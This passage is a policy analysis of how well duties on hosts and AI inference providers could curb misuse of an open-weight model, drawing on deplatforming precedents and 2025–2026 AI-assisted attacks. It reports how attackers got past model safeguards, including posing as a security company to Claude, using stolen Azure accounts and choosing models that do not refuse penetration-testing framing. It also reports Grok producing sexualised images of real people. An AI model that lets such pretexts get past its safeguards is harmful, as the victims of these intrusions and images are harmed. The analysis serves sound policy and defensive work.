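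The Supreme Court upheld the law on 17 January 2025 in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland*, two days before the ban took effect. TikTok warned that it would have to shut down unless the government reassured its suppliers. It went offline for Americans late on 18 January, and Apple and Google removed it from their stores. Service resumed about 14 hours later, after President-elect Donald Trump promised that suppliers would not be punished. Apple and Google waited until 13 February to restore the app.

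The threat of fines therefore worked within hours, before anyone had paid one. But it also pushed some users to RedNote, another Chinese app. Reuters reported that more than 700,000 people joined RedNote in two days that week.

On 20 January Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days and to send each supplier a letter saying that it had not broken the law. MuckRock's *Attorney General Letters Implementing Executive Order 14166* quotes the order. By July he had delayed the ban three times, AppleInsider reported, although the law allowed only one extension. Lawfare lists ten companies that received letters, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. The department wrote to Google that it was "irrevocably relinquishing" any claims. Legal experts told the journalist Charlie Savage that Trump was in effect claiming a constitutional power to excuse private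 companies from a statute.

In December 2025 TikTok signed a deal to move its American business into a joint venture with investors including Oracle, according to NewsRadio 910 WLTP's *TikTok Signs Deal To Launch New US Joint Venture* (2025). When the deal closed in January 2026, ByteDance kept 19.9%, just below the legal limit, and users kept the same app. In August 2026 the administration lifted the ban on TikTok on federal devices, according to Sunil's *Trump lifts TikTok ban on federal devices after ownership transfer* (2026). Masnick, Bode and colleagues object in *tiktok ban*, a collection of Techdirt posts, that the separate law behind the device ban is still in force and seems to cover the current app.

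The hosting ban thus helped bring about a change of ownership, about a year late. The same law would not apply to K3 on an American service such as Together AI, because it covers apps that a foreign-controlled company operates, and Together AI runs the service, not Moonshot. Congress would have to write a law about the model itself. That law would be less effective than the TikTok ban, because the TikTok app is useless once the company's servers stop, while a downloaded copy of K3 keeps working.

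### The disconnection of McColo

McColo was a Californian company that rented out servers. Its customers included the operators of several large botnets, networks of infected computers that sent much of the world's spam. Complaints to McColo achieved little. In November 2008 the Washington Post showed the results of an investigation to the two companies that connected McColo to the internet, and they cut it off on 11 November. The infected computers kept running but could no longer receive instructions.

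Clayton (2009), in *How much did shutting down McColo help?*, examined seven weeks of email at a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. Spam dropped sharply the day after the web host McColo was disconnected, while ordinary email stayed at about its usual level. One filter had rejected as many as 900,000 messages a day to addresses that did not exist, but rejected only about 50,000 a day afterwards.

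Estimates of the worldwide drop in spam ranged from 5% to 90%, partly because some firms counted spam only after their first filters had removed most of it. Spamhaus, an organisation that tracks spammers, measured a fall of about 60%. When McColo briefly got a new connection, Spamhaus saw the infected computers start sending spam again within hours.

Google (2009) measured a fall of 70%. By January, spam had risen 156% from its low point, which put it at

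30% × 2.56 ≈ 77%

of its old level. It was fully back by the second half of March, according to Google's *Spam data and trends* (2009). If the recovery was steady, the disconnection prevented about 35% of four months' spam, or roughly six weeks' worth. That is a large benefit from a decision by two companies, even though it was temporary.

The next disconnection, of the host 3FN in June 2009, had a smaller effect. Spam fell by only 30%, according to Google figures that CircleID (2009) quotes. Google suspected that after McColo was disconnected, the spammers had built sturdier botnets and were taking care not to expose another host. A criminal who runs K3 on rented servers could similarly prepare by keeping a second account with another provider.

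### Blocking one piracy site or many

British courts have ordered internet providers to block websites that help people find pirated films. The films stay online, and anyone can get round a block by using another piracy site or a virtual private network (VPN), which hides where a user is connecting from. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) studied three rounds of blocking by providers that together had 98% of the market. It compared frequent users of the blocked sites with people who had rarely or never used them, before and after each round.

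| Sites blocked | Effect on other piracy | Affected users' visits to paid legal sites |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (The Pirate Bay, May 2012) | More visits to other piracy sites | No lasting change |
| 19 (November 2013) | Fewer visits to sites that store pirated films, but no fall at file-sharing sites | Up 8% |
| 53 (November 2014) | Fewer visits to unblocked piracy sites | Up 7–12% |

The Pirate Bay was the most popular piracy site in the country, but its users already knew of others. When courts blocked dozens of sites at once, people had to search for an unfamiliar one and risk a virus, and some paid for a legal service instead.

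Danaher and colleagues concluded that the inconvenience was a more likely cause than fear of being caught. Fear should have reduced every kind of piracy, but visits to file-sharing sites did not fall in 2013.

The effect was real but small. Affected users averaged about 2.4 visits a month to legal sites, so the increase was roughly one extra visit every four to six months. The researchers observed only the three months after each round, and people may have found new piracy sites later. Their research centre also receives donations from the film industry's trade association, although the study states that the industry had no control over it.

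For K3, a duty on Together AI alone would resemble the block of The Pirate Bay, and a duty on all the large providers would resemble the block of 53 sites.

### Kiwi Farms

Kiwi Farms is a forum whose members harass people online and sometimes in person. Card companies dropped it in 2016, and hundreds of small hosts refused it between 2014 and 2019, with no visible effect on its activity. In August 2022 a Canadian transgender activist whom members had harassed started a campaign to make larger companies drop it too.

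*No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2023) tracked the results using the forum's complete public archive of 10 million posts, its chat groups on the messaging app Telegram, and estimates of web traffic. Cloudflare, which protected the site from attacks, dropped it 12 days after the campaign began. A Russian competitor replaced Cloudflare but left two days later. Other suppliers also withdrew, and in October several of the companies that carry traffic between large parts of the internet refused to carry traffic for the forum. The site disappeared completely for about a week in September and another in October.

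By the end of the year the forum was stable again, with about half its previous posts, active users and traffic. Members had moved to Telegram while it was down and returned when it came back. Few moved to its main rival.

Vu and colleagues found that 87% of casual users left, compared with about half of the core users, who had written 80% of the posts. Both departure rates probably exaggerate the effect, because they seem to count everyone who had posted since 2013, including people who had lost interest years earlier. The halving of daily activity is better evidence of the effect. Publicity also attracted nearly 1,500 new users, whose posts were unusually abusive for the first few weeks.

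The forum survived mainly because its owner had copies of everything and kept working to restore it. He founded his own hosting company and built his own protection against attacks. The campaigners lost interest within weeks, once they thought they had won. Nobody measured whether the members harassed fewer people afterwards.

### Parler

Parler was a social network popular with the American far right and had about 2.3 million daily users. After the attack on the Capitol in January 2021, Apple and Google removed its app and Amazon stopped hosting it. Parler was offline for roughly six weeks.

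*Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* (Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2023) compared 344 Parler users with 652 similar people who used other fringe sites but did not use Parler much. The data came from people who had agreed to let a research company track their devices. On phones, Parler's removal reduced the chance that a Parler user visited Parler on a given day by 17.6 percentage points, but raised the chance that they visited another fringe site by 15.9 points. On desktop computers, the figures were 7.4 and 10.9 points. Parler users' overall use of fringe sites did not change significantly.

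Parler's suppliers achieved more by setting conditions for its return than by removing it. After the removal, its users could move to free and very similar sites, such as Gab and Rumble, which Amazon's decision did not affect. But Parler had to adopt stricter rules to get back into the app stores, and *Impact of Stricter Content Moderation on Parler's Users' Discourse* (2023) found that its existing users then wrote less abusive posts, although they shared more links to unreliable sources.

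Removal also seems to work better on people who need a large audience, and a fraudster who uses K3 doesn't need one. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (2024) found that banned influencers got less attention across the internet, not only on the platform that banned them.

### FOSTA and the websites that moved abroad

FOSTA, a 2018 law meant to reduce sex trafficking, weakened websites' Section 230 protection. It also criminalized running a website with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution, with a maximum sentence of ten years in prison, or 25 in the most serious cases.

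Some companies acted before the bill became law. Craigslist closed its entire American personals section within two days of the Senate vote, including ordinary dating advertisements, saying it could not risk its other services. Hamdani's theory predicts this kind of caution.

The US Government Accountability Office reported in June 2021 that prosecutors had used FOSTA's new criminal offense only once by that March, because they already had racketeering and money-laundering laws that worked. One person had sought damages under FOSTA, and a court had dismissed the claim.

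The review also described how the market had split into many smaller sites, some of which had moved their servers or owners abroad. Police found it harder to get evidence from the sites abroad. Backpage had usually answered police requests for records, and after it closed the FBI became much less able to identify victims and traffickers. FOSTA is only partly responsible for these changes, because the FBI seized Backpage under older laws five days before the president signed FOSTA. The review did not establish whether trafficking rose or fell.

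Inference providers raise the same problem. A large American provider can keep records and answer a court order. If a duty drives its worst customers to a provider that keeps no records, the police may lose their best evidence, even if the new service is slower and more expensive.

### Apps and sites that make fake nude images

"Nudify" services use AI to turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. The models are free, but a website or app saves the user from installing one. Many of these services depend on well-known companies. In July 2025 the publication Indicator examined 85 nudify websites. Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or delivered content for 62 of them, and 54 let visitors sign in with a Google account. Together the sites averaged 18.5 million visitors a month.

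Nudify apps also depend on advertising. In June 2025 Meta sued the Hong Kong company behind a group of these apps called CrushAI, which had repeatedly got advertisements past Meta's checks. An earlier investigation had found that about 90% of visits to one Crush site came from Facebook and Instagram. A service like this would lose most of its customers if Meta blocked its advertisements, even if every host continued to serve it.

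In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 popular nudify sites, which had received 200 million visits in six months. By June 2025 ten of the sites were offline or no longer available in California, and one company had agreed to pay $100,000. But a month later Indicator found 85 nudify sites, so the lawsuit had not come close to ending the trade.

One closure did last. MrDeepfakes, the largest site for fake pornographic videos, shut down in May 2025 after a supplier withdrew. Its operators wrote that they had lost data and could not continue. They apparently had no usable copy of the data or did not want to start again, unlike the owner of Kiwi Farms.

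App stores had missed many of these services. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a campaign group, found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could make fake nudes. People had downloaded them 705 million times, though many were general image editors that most users probably never misused. Apple removed 28 of the apps and Google suspended others. Both stores already banned such apps, so the problem was enforcement. Telegram had similar trouble in 2024. After it deleted a number of nudify bots, one operator told users he would make another the next day.

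The largest known burst of fake sexual images came from a mainstream service. Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X found that its chatbot, Grok, would undress people in photographs on request. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days. X limited the feature to paying users and then blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes. Grok still made many such images in private when Reuters tested it after these limits.

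Most of those users could have found a nudify site months earlier but evidently had not bothered. This suggests that restrictions on mainstream services can prevent a great deal of casual abuse, even though committed abusers can still download models, as they did with the ones Civitai deleted. No study appears to have measured how many people any of these removals spared from abuse.

Congress has focused on the images themselves. Since 19 May 2026 the Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove an intimate image, real or fake, within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it shows. The requirement helps victims whichever tool made the image, but only after someone has published it.

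### When the effects last

Removals had the most lasting effect when they closed many access routes at once and users had a substitute they would accept. British film pirates, for example, could subscribe to Netflix. Parler's users also had a substitute, but it was Gab, the kind of platform that Amazon's decision to stop hosting Parler was supposed to discourage. The effect of a duty therefore depends partly on whether the nearest substitute is lawful and, if it is not, whether the duty covers it too.

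Services that depend on having many users are easier to damage than those that need only a server. A nudify site loses money when advertisements stop bringing in new customers, and a forum loses part of its appeal when casual members leave. The spammers who used McColo needed only a host for their control servers, and they recovered completely.

Committed operators can undo much of the effect of this pressure by keeping a service running for everyone else. Most Kiwi Farms members did not need to know how to run a forum under attack, because the owner did it for them. Likewise, one skilled person who keeps a copy of K3 running on an obscure host can serve many people who could not set it up themselves.

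A company that uses K3 because it is cheap is like the film pirates, because it can switch to another model for a little more money. A criminal who needs a model without safeguards is more like the spammers. A legal duty should at least last longer than a social media campaign, because a regulator can keep looking for new hosts after the public has lost interest. But Apple and Google obeyed the TikTok ban for less than four weeks before the government persuaded them that they could safely ignore it.

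## Where harmful users run their models

The public record from 2025 and 2026 only partly supports the main objection to duties on intermediaries, which is that malicious users avoid the firms under a duty. In most of the attacks whose details are known, the attackers used a model that a company ran for them. But several of those companies were Chinese developers or obscure resellers, which a duty on American firms would not have covered.

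### What threat reports miss

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft publish reports about people who misuse their services. Each company can see what happens on its own machines, but almost nothing of what happens when someone runs a model on a private computer. Anthropic's 2026 analysis of malicious activity includes 13,873 observations, and nobody could compile a similar count for private computers.

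Suppose, for illustration, that 60 criminal groups use hosted models and 40 run models privately. If investigators catch 30% of the hosted groups and 3% of the private ones, they will find, on average, 18 groups that use hosted models and 1.2 that run models privately. About 94% of the groups in their reports would then use hosted models, although the true share is 60%.

Evidence from the attackers' own servers is less biased. Security companies sometimes find a server that an attacker has left open to the internet, with settings that show which model the attacker used and how they connected to it. Those settings would usually reveal a private model as readily as a hosted one. But these discoveries come from careless attackers, and a careful one who runs a model on a private machine may never appear in a report.

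### Accounts with American developers

The best-known case involves a closed model. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to try to break into about 30 companies and government agencies. The group succeeded in a few cases. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the group got past Claude's safeguards by posing as a security company, and that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work by itself.

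Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, so its rules on who may open an account had failed to keep the group out. But Anthropic detected the group through monitoring and closed its accounts over about ten days. The group could have used a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines, where Anthropic would have seen nothing. Presumably it chose Claude because Claude was better at the work.

Ordinary criminals have made the same choice. In August 2025 Anthropic described an extortionist who had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations. That October, OpenAI said it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, including networks of scammers, propagandists and hackers. Some of the people it banned had also looked into automating their work with DeepSeek, so closing an account does not necessarily stop the misuse.

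In early 2026 Amazon reported that a Russian-speaking criminal with limited skills had used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. The security company Arete concluded from the campaign that AI makes attackers more efficient at scale but does not replace technical skill.

### Stolen accounts and resellers

Some people reach a hosted model through someone else's account. Microsoft sued a group it calls Storm-2139, which had collected paying customers' credentials and used them to get into Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service. The group resold this access, along with instructions for making forbidden content, including fake sexual images of celebrities. An identity check would have given Microsoft the names of those customers rather than the people using their accounts.

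Criminals also buy tools that only appear to be private. The sellers of Xanthorox, a hacking assistant, advertised it as an AI model running on their own servers. Google found in early 2026 that it relied on commercial models, including Google's own Gemini. Its customers may have thought they had avoided every intermediary, but the developers of those models could still cut them off.

Attackers hide from some developers more than others. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined an attacker who reached Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex through a third-party proxy service, which made the requests harder to trace. The same attacker used DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen directly through the developers' own services. This suggests that the attacker was more worried about American companies than Chinese ones.

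### Malware that sends requests to a model

In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team found malware that Russian military hackers had emailed to government officials. Once on a computer, the malware used a Qwen model, through Hugging Face's inference service, to generate commands for collecting information and documents. Google later described this as the first malware it had seen query a language model in a live operation.

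Hugging Face could have stopped the malware from getting new commands by closing the accounts it used. The hackers accepted this weakness even though the model, with 32 billion parameters, was small enough to run on a gaming computer. Running their own server would have cost little, but a victim's security staff are less likely to suspect requests to a well-known AI site than requests to an unknown machine.

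Other malware uses closed models. *Infosecurity Magazine* lists an Android program that uses Gemini to stay on a phone, which the security company ESET analysed. In August 2025, ESET found ransomware that instead got its instructions from OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b through Ollama, a free program for running models privately. The ransomware turned out to be a prototype by researchers at New York University. The design worked, but no criminal is known to have used it.

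### The South Korean bank breaches

In late September and early October 2026, someone broke into at least seven South Korean financial institutions, according to *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026). The attacks exposed the personal data of about 67,000 people, nearly all of them customers of Shinhan Bank or Yegaram Savings Bank.

The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China treat the breaches as an early warning about Chinese open-weight models, because a DeepSeek model powered the attacker's software. However, the attacker probably accessed the model through a company rather than downloading the weights and avoiding every intermediary.

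The software, ARTEX, is a Chinese tool for penetration testing, in which security staff attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. A user types a goal in ordinary language, and several AI agents try to achieve it. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) explains that ARTEX has no model of its own and connects to outside providers of models such as Claude, GPT, DeepSeek and Kimi.

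The security company CrowdStrike found servers left open by a hacker who targeted South Korean banks. *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026) reports that ARTEX, the hacker's AI tool, mainly used the model DeepSeek v4.1-flash. *Hacker Used ARTEX AI and Claude Agents to Target South Korean Banks* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike believes the hacker probably reached the model through a reseller, a site that passes customers' requests on to a model. The reseller may have bought access from DeepSeek or another provider, or run the weights itself. An American duty would have applied only if an American company was involved.

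News reports also said the attacker had used Claude. The attacker certainly used Claude Code, but people can connect that program to other companies' models, and some sessions ran on Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6. Anyone who counts attacks by the name of the software could therefore blame the wrong developer.

The FBI found that attackers who use ARTEX mostly choose Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family. It gives three reasons: the models are capable enough, they are cheap, and they do not visibly refuse requests that users present as penetration testing. A criminal who can use a hosted model this way has little reason to download one and remove its safeguards.

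The developer of ARTEX took it off the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October and made it closed-source, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026). Other people's copies and a commercial version stayed available. In early November researchers found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels open to the internet. These panels direct attacks or legitimate tests, so their number does not show how many people run a model privately. Attacks with ARTEX and similar software were still going on in December, according to the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026).

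### What attackers rent servers for

Attackers rent many servers, but usually not to run models. Security Affairs' *Claude Code and DeepSeek Powered Chinese Cyber Espionage Campaign* describes a group that used 13 servers from four Hong Kong hosting companies. Three of the servers ran the same software for scouting targets, which doesn't need the expensive chips that a large model needs.

A host would probably have found no Chinese models if it had searched such servers, but checking its customers' identities might have made the group's work harder, whichever models the group used. This is a reason to separate the two duties. Most of these attackers use rented machines to launch attacks, and a know-your-customer duty can cover that use without any reference to AI.

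### Models on private machines

The clearest case of hackers running models privately comes from North Korea. In 2026 the South Korean security company Genians examined logs from servers that Kimsuky, a state hacking group, used to control its malware. The group had installed Ollama, GPT4All and Msty, three programs for running models locally. It had also set up GPT4All to answer questions using a collection of documents, which might include stolen ones. Genians points out that a local model sends no conversations to an outside company, which makes it attractive to a state.

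Kimsuky was still learning to use language models. The servers held Korean blog posts that explained how to add a language model to a program, and Genians found no sign that the group had trained a model. The group had also collected software for connecting to OpenAI's services, so it was apparently not committed to running models privately.

Private use is much more common for abusive images. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse material, has warned since 2023 that offenders create it with open image models on their own computers. They can do this offline, so no company can see their requests. Image models are small, and offenders don't need the kind of agent that can spend hours working through a bank's network.

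Surveys of exposed servers give some idea of how many people run language models themselves. Ollama, a program for running these models, normally accepts requests only from the computer it is installed on, but some owners open it to the internet, often by mistake. In September 2025 Cisco's researchers found just over 1,100 such servers in a short search, and about a fifth of them would run a model for anyone who asked. In January 2026 SentinelOne and Censys reported finding 175,000 servers in 130 countries over 293 days of searching. About 23,000 of these were online consistently and accounted for most of the activity.

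Most of the owners are probably hobbyists, students and companies. SentinelOne and Censys identified at least 201 servers with settings meant to turn off a model's safeguards, but they could not see what most people asked their models. They also missed every server behind a working firewall, which is where a careful criminal would keep one. The surveys show that private use is widespread, but not how much of it is harmful.

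In January 2026 the security company Pillar Security described criminals who searched for other people's exposed AI servers and resold access to them. A buyer can use a model without an account at a known provider, and the server's owner pays for the electricity.

### Which duties would have applied

The table compares six of these cases. Its last column covers a duty that would forbid American companies from serving Chinese models, such as the hosting order that Trump officials considered in 2025.

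| Who used the model | How they reached it | Who could have refused | Would the duty have applied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese state group, 2025 | Accounts with Anthropic | Anthropic | No, the model was American |
| Storm-2139 | Stolen Azure accounts | Microsoft | No, the models were American |
| Russian malware, 2025 | Hugging Face's inference service | Hugging Face | Yes |
| Attacker of Korean banks, 2026 | Probably a reseller of DeepSeek | The reseller and its supplier | Only if one of them was American |
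| Attacker studied by Unit 42 | DeepSeek and Qwen directly, Claude Code and Codex through a proxy | The developers and the proxy | No for the direct connections |
| Kimsuky, 2026 | Servers it controlled | Perhaps a cloud host, if it rented them | Only if an American host was involved |

Someone other than the attacker ran the model in at least four of the six cases, and probably in five, so the claim that malicious users avoid intermediaries is mostly wrong here. But the duty would clearly have applied in only one case. A duty on developers and inference providers to monitor for misuse, wherever the model was made, would also have covered Anthropic and Microsoft, which were already monitoring. It still would not have covered DeepSeek's own service. The six cases were chosen because their details are public, so they cannot give a reliable percentage, but they show that the number of cases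 a duty covers depends heavily on which firms it applies to.

### What it costs to run a model privately

To run well, a model needs enough fast memory to hold its weights. The amount is roughly the number of parameters multiplied by the number of bits that store each one, divided by eight to convert bits to bytes. For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that the Russian malware used, compressed to 4 bits per parameter, this gives

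32 billion × 4 ÷ 8 = 16 billion bytes, or 16 gigabytes.

A gaming card with 24 gigabytes of memory can hold this with some room left for the conversation. Kimi K3 takes nearly 100 times as much memory. Its files already average about 4.5 bits per parameter, so a user cannot shrink them much further without making the answers worse.

The rental prices below, 50 cents an hour for a gaming card and $3 an hour for each H200, are assumptions. The purchase price for K3 uses the average that Nanos and colleagues found for servers reaching China through Malaysia and Indonesia.

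| | 32-billion-parameter model | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory for the weights | 16 GB | 1,560 GB |
| Hardware | One gaming card | Two servers with eight H200s each |
| Price to buy | About $2,000 | About $700,000–900,000 |
| Price to rent for an hour | $0.50 | $48 |
| Price to rent for 30 days | $360 | About $35,000 |

Setting up the small model takes little skill. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes how free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio let people run compressed models on consumer hardware, away from the monitoring that a cloud service can provide. Splitting K3 across two servers and keeping it running takes an experienced engineer. A user could instead run it from a large server's ordinary memory, which is cheaper but much slower.

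Speed matters to an attacker who uses agents, because agents read and write large amounts of text. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) reports that a group CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda targeted more than 200 organisations. Activity from one ARTEX controller targeted at least 14 countries in 11 days. The Korean journalist 송 reports in *FBI, AI 해킹도구 ARTEX 악용 경보…저장소 내려도 포크·상용판이 계속 돈다* (2026) that this controller used more than 1.4 billion input tokens, the pieces of words that a model reads. That averages almost 1,500 tokens a second over the 11 days.

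At 30 cents per million tokens, about what DeepSeek charged in late 2025, the input would have cost

1,400 × $0.30 = $420.

Renting even one server with eight H200s for the same 11 days would have cost

8 × $3 × 264 hours = $6,336,

or about 15 times as much. The hosted service is cheaper because many customers share its chips, while a private server costs the same when it is idle. The output would have added something to the $420, but agents usually read far more than they write.

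A state or a successful gang can easily pay the extra $6,000 for secrecy, but attackers who already feel safe with a Chinese service or a reseller may not think it worth the money. Attackers prefer hosted models while these are cheap and easy to get, but a stricter duty or a ban could change that.

### How quickly capabilities reach a home computer

Hardware is getting cheaper, but too slowly for people to run K3 at home soon. Gomes cites an estimate from Stanford University that hardware costs fall by about 30% a year. At that rate, machines that cost $800,000 today would still cost about $134,000 in five years.

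Small models improve much faster than hardware prices fall. In August 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that a single top gaming graphics card could run models that matched the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. The estimate relied on general tests of knowledge and reasoning. Small models often do worse on long tasks than their test scores suggest, so the lag is probably longer for an agent that can break into a network.

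Users can also get more out of a small model by letting it work longer on each problem. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that matched o3-mini, a larger OpenAI reasoning model, when researchers had it produce many attempts and combine them. They warn that as this method narrows the gap with closed models, malicious users may turn to open-weight models because they would no longer have to get round closed models' safeguards. But the extra attempts require more computing, so running a model this way loses some of the speed that a large campaign needs.

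Rule-makers would have little time to act between when a dangerous ability appears in a closed model and when an open model with the same ability is released. In the September 2026 test that the House committees cite, Zhipu's newest model matched Anthropic's Mythos Preview at building cyberattack tools. Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview from general release five months earlier. The committees conclude that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity.

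The US standards agency's rating supports only part of this conclusion, because it ranks Zhipu's model against other open models and not against Mythos Preview. The direct comparison comes from one developer and covers one skill. Still, British and American institutes had found K3 well below the frontier two months earlier, so the best open-weight models improved quickly.

Five months is also not much less than six. The larger change is that Anthropic could decide who used Mythos Preview, while Zhipu cannot control who uses a model it has published. If Epoch AI's estimate applied to hacking, a model as capable as Mythos Preview would first run on a gaming card between October 2026 and April 2027. That is probably too early, for the reasons above, but a delay of a year or two would still be short compared with the twelve years Congress took to fully fund the removal of Huawei's equipment.

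Many attacks don't need such a capable model. The attacker of the Korean banks relied mainly on DeepSeek v4.1-flash, a cheap model, and the chairman of South Korea's Financial Services Commission admitted that defences had been inadequate "even in some very basic areas" (Lee, 2026, *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*). A duty limited to the most capable models would not have covered the model used in that attack.

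### Casual abusers, organised criminals and states

Casual abusers mostly use whatever is easiest. The millions of people who visited nudify sites or asked Grok to undress someone were using a service run by a company, and a duty on that company would cover nearly all of this use. The main exception is hobbyists who run a downloaded image model on a gaming graphics card. Casual abusers may also be starting to hack. Arete thought in early 2026 that attackers still needed technical skill, but by November the FBI was warning that ARTEX lets people with minimal expertise run complex attacks. These people are likely to need a hosted model, because they probably lack the skill to set up K3 on two servers.

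Organised criminals usually use intermediaries too, but they choose them carefully. They open accounts under false names, steal other people's, or buy from resellers who don't check who their customers are. American developers can catch some of these criminals by monitoring requests. A duty on American providers of Chinese models covers few of them as long as DeepSeek and its resellers will sell to them. For simple work, such as writing scam emails, they can switch to running a small model themselves for the price of a gaming graphics card. A gang that wants dozens of agents attacking at once has a stronger reason to stay with a hosted service.

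States have the most choice of where to run models. A Chinese group can use DeepSeek's own service in China, and North Korea has started to experiment with private models. Any large state can afford the two servers that K3 needs. State hackers have still chosen to use Claude and Hugging Face, and their use of Claude gave Anthropic a chance to discover the operation. An intermediary can make a state's work less convenient and sometimes expose it, but cannot stop a state from using a model whose weights are public.

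## How much harm a partial control prevents, and what could extend it

A duty on American inference providers would take Kimi K3 away from most businesses but would hardly affect North Korea. A short formula gives a rough estimate for each kind of user:

share prevented = g × b × (1 − d × e)

- g is coverage, the share of the use (or of the harm) that passes through firms under the duty.
- b is the share of this covered use that the firms manage to stop.
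- d is displacement, the share of the people stopped who resume outside the duty.
- e is how effective those people are there compared with before. At 1 they do as much as they used to, and at 0.5 they do half as much.

If skilled attackers attempt 100 attacks, 30 pass through covered firms (g = 0.3), which stop 15 of them (b = 0.5). Nine in ten of the stopped attackers resume elsewhere (d = 0.9) and are 90% as effective as before (e = 0.9), so about 12 of the 15 attacks happen anyway and the duty prevents about three.

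| | g | b | d | e | Share prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary business use | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.1 | 1 | 77% |
| Casual abuse | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 32% |
| Skilled attackers | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 3% |

These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured the four terms for K3. They are based on the assumptions that few companies would risk using an unlawful host, that half of casual abusers would give up when a service refused them, and that most skilled attackers would find another supplier.

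The effect on use can be very different from the effect on harm. Suppose skilled attackers are 1% of K3's users and cause 90% of the harm, ordinary business users make up the rest, and everyone uses the model equally. Then

fall in use = 0.99 × 77% + 0.01 × 3% ≈ 76%

fall in harm = 0.10 × 77% + 0.90 × 3% ≈ 10%

A government worried about economic dependence could fairly call this a success. A government trying to stop attacks could cite the same 76% but would have achieved almost nothing, because harm falls only slightly and three-quarters of that fall comes from ordinary users.

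### Which term matters most

The next table shows what happens if one term becomes perfect and the others stay the same.

| | Business use | Casual abuse | Skilled attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 77% | 32% | 3% |
| Covered firms handle all use (g = 1) | 86% | 45% | 10% |
| Firms stop everything they cover (b = 1) | 81% | 53% | 6% |
| Nobody resumes outside (d = 0) | 86% | 42% | 15% |

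For business use, every term is already good, so the main danger is that one gets worse. If half of the blocked companies switched to another provider, the share prevented would drop from 77% to 43%. This is another reason to put the duty on all the large providers at once.

How much casual abuse the law prevents depends most on how well the firms carry out their duties. If Meta fails to recognise a nudify site, the site's advertisements stay up, however many companies the law covers.

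For skilled attackers, the most important factor is displacement. Most would carry on elsewhere, so even if the law covered every firm they now use and those firms stopped every attack, the duty would prevent only 19% of the harm. To prevent more, a government has to make it harder for these attackers to resume or make them less effective when they do.

The formula treats the four terms as independent, but they are not. A provider that monitors its customers more strictly raises b but may also drive the worst of them away, which lowers g. The formula also leaves out change over time. After McColo was disconnected, displacement was low for some weeks, then rose until spam had returned to its earlier level.

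### Whether restriction disarms defenders

Some opponents argue that restrictions can increase harm, because defenders obey the law and lose a useful tool while attackers keep it. Hugging Face has already had to use an open Chinese model to analyse an attack after closed American models refused.

A ban that slightly reduces attacks can still do net harm if it also weakens defenders. Imagine that banks face 1,000 attacks a year and their security staff, who use K3 to find weaknesses before attackers do, stop 200 of them, so 800 succeed. A ban on K3 then reduces attacks by 3%, to 970. If the staff still stop a fifth, 776 attacks succeed, which is 24 fewer than before. If their replacement model is worse and they stop only 17%, about 805 succeed, which is five more than before.

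Restriction can also make attackers more dangerous. Someone who loses an account with a monitored service may move to a copy of K3 without safeguards and get more done, which raises e above 1 in the formula. If e is 1.2 and the other numbers for skilled attackers stay the same, harm rises by about 1%.

Gomes similarly argues that restrictions push people from auditable services to places with little oversight. He cites a 2025 survey by the research firm Gartner, in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using forbidden AI tools, and a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. This is good evidence that people get round restrictions, but it does not show that defenders end up worse off. Gomes expects more people to stay where they can be audited if governments offer an alternative, such as subsidised access to a monitored cloud service.

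Supporters of restrictions can reply that defenders lose only the difference between K3 and the best model they are still allowed to use. A law can also exempt security research, as several American proposals do. Attackers lose time and scale. A software company may need a few weeks to fix a flaw, so even a month's delay before attackers get a capable model has some value. A gang that has to run K3 on its own two servers can attack fewer targets than one that buys access from a large service.

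The argument about defenders is strongest in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need the same skills. It is much weaker for fake nude images, because the victims have no use for the model that made them.

### What happens when suppliers screen DNA orders

Companies that make synthetic DNA have more experience than AI firms in refusing dangerous customers. A laboratory sends them a genetic sequence and receives the physical DNA. Careful suppliers compare the sequence with those of known pathogens and check who is ordering. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* calls the suppliers gatekeepers. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, a voluntary group, have committed to both checks, and according to a commonly quoted estimate they hold about 80% of the world market.

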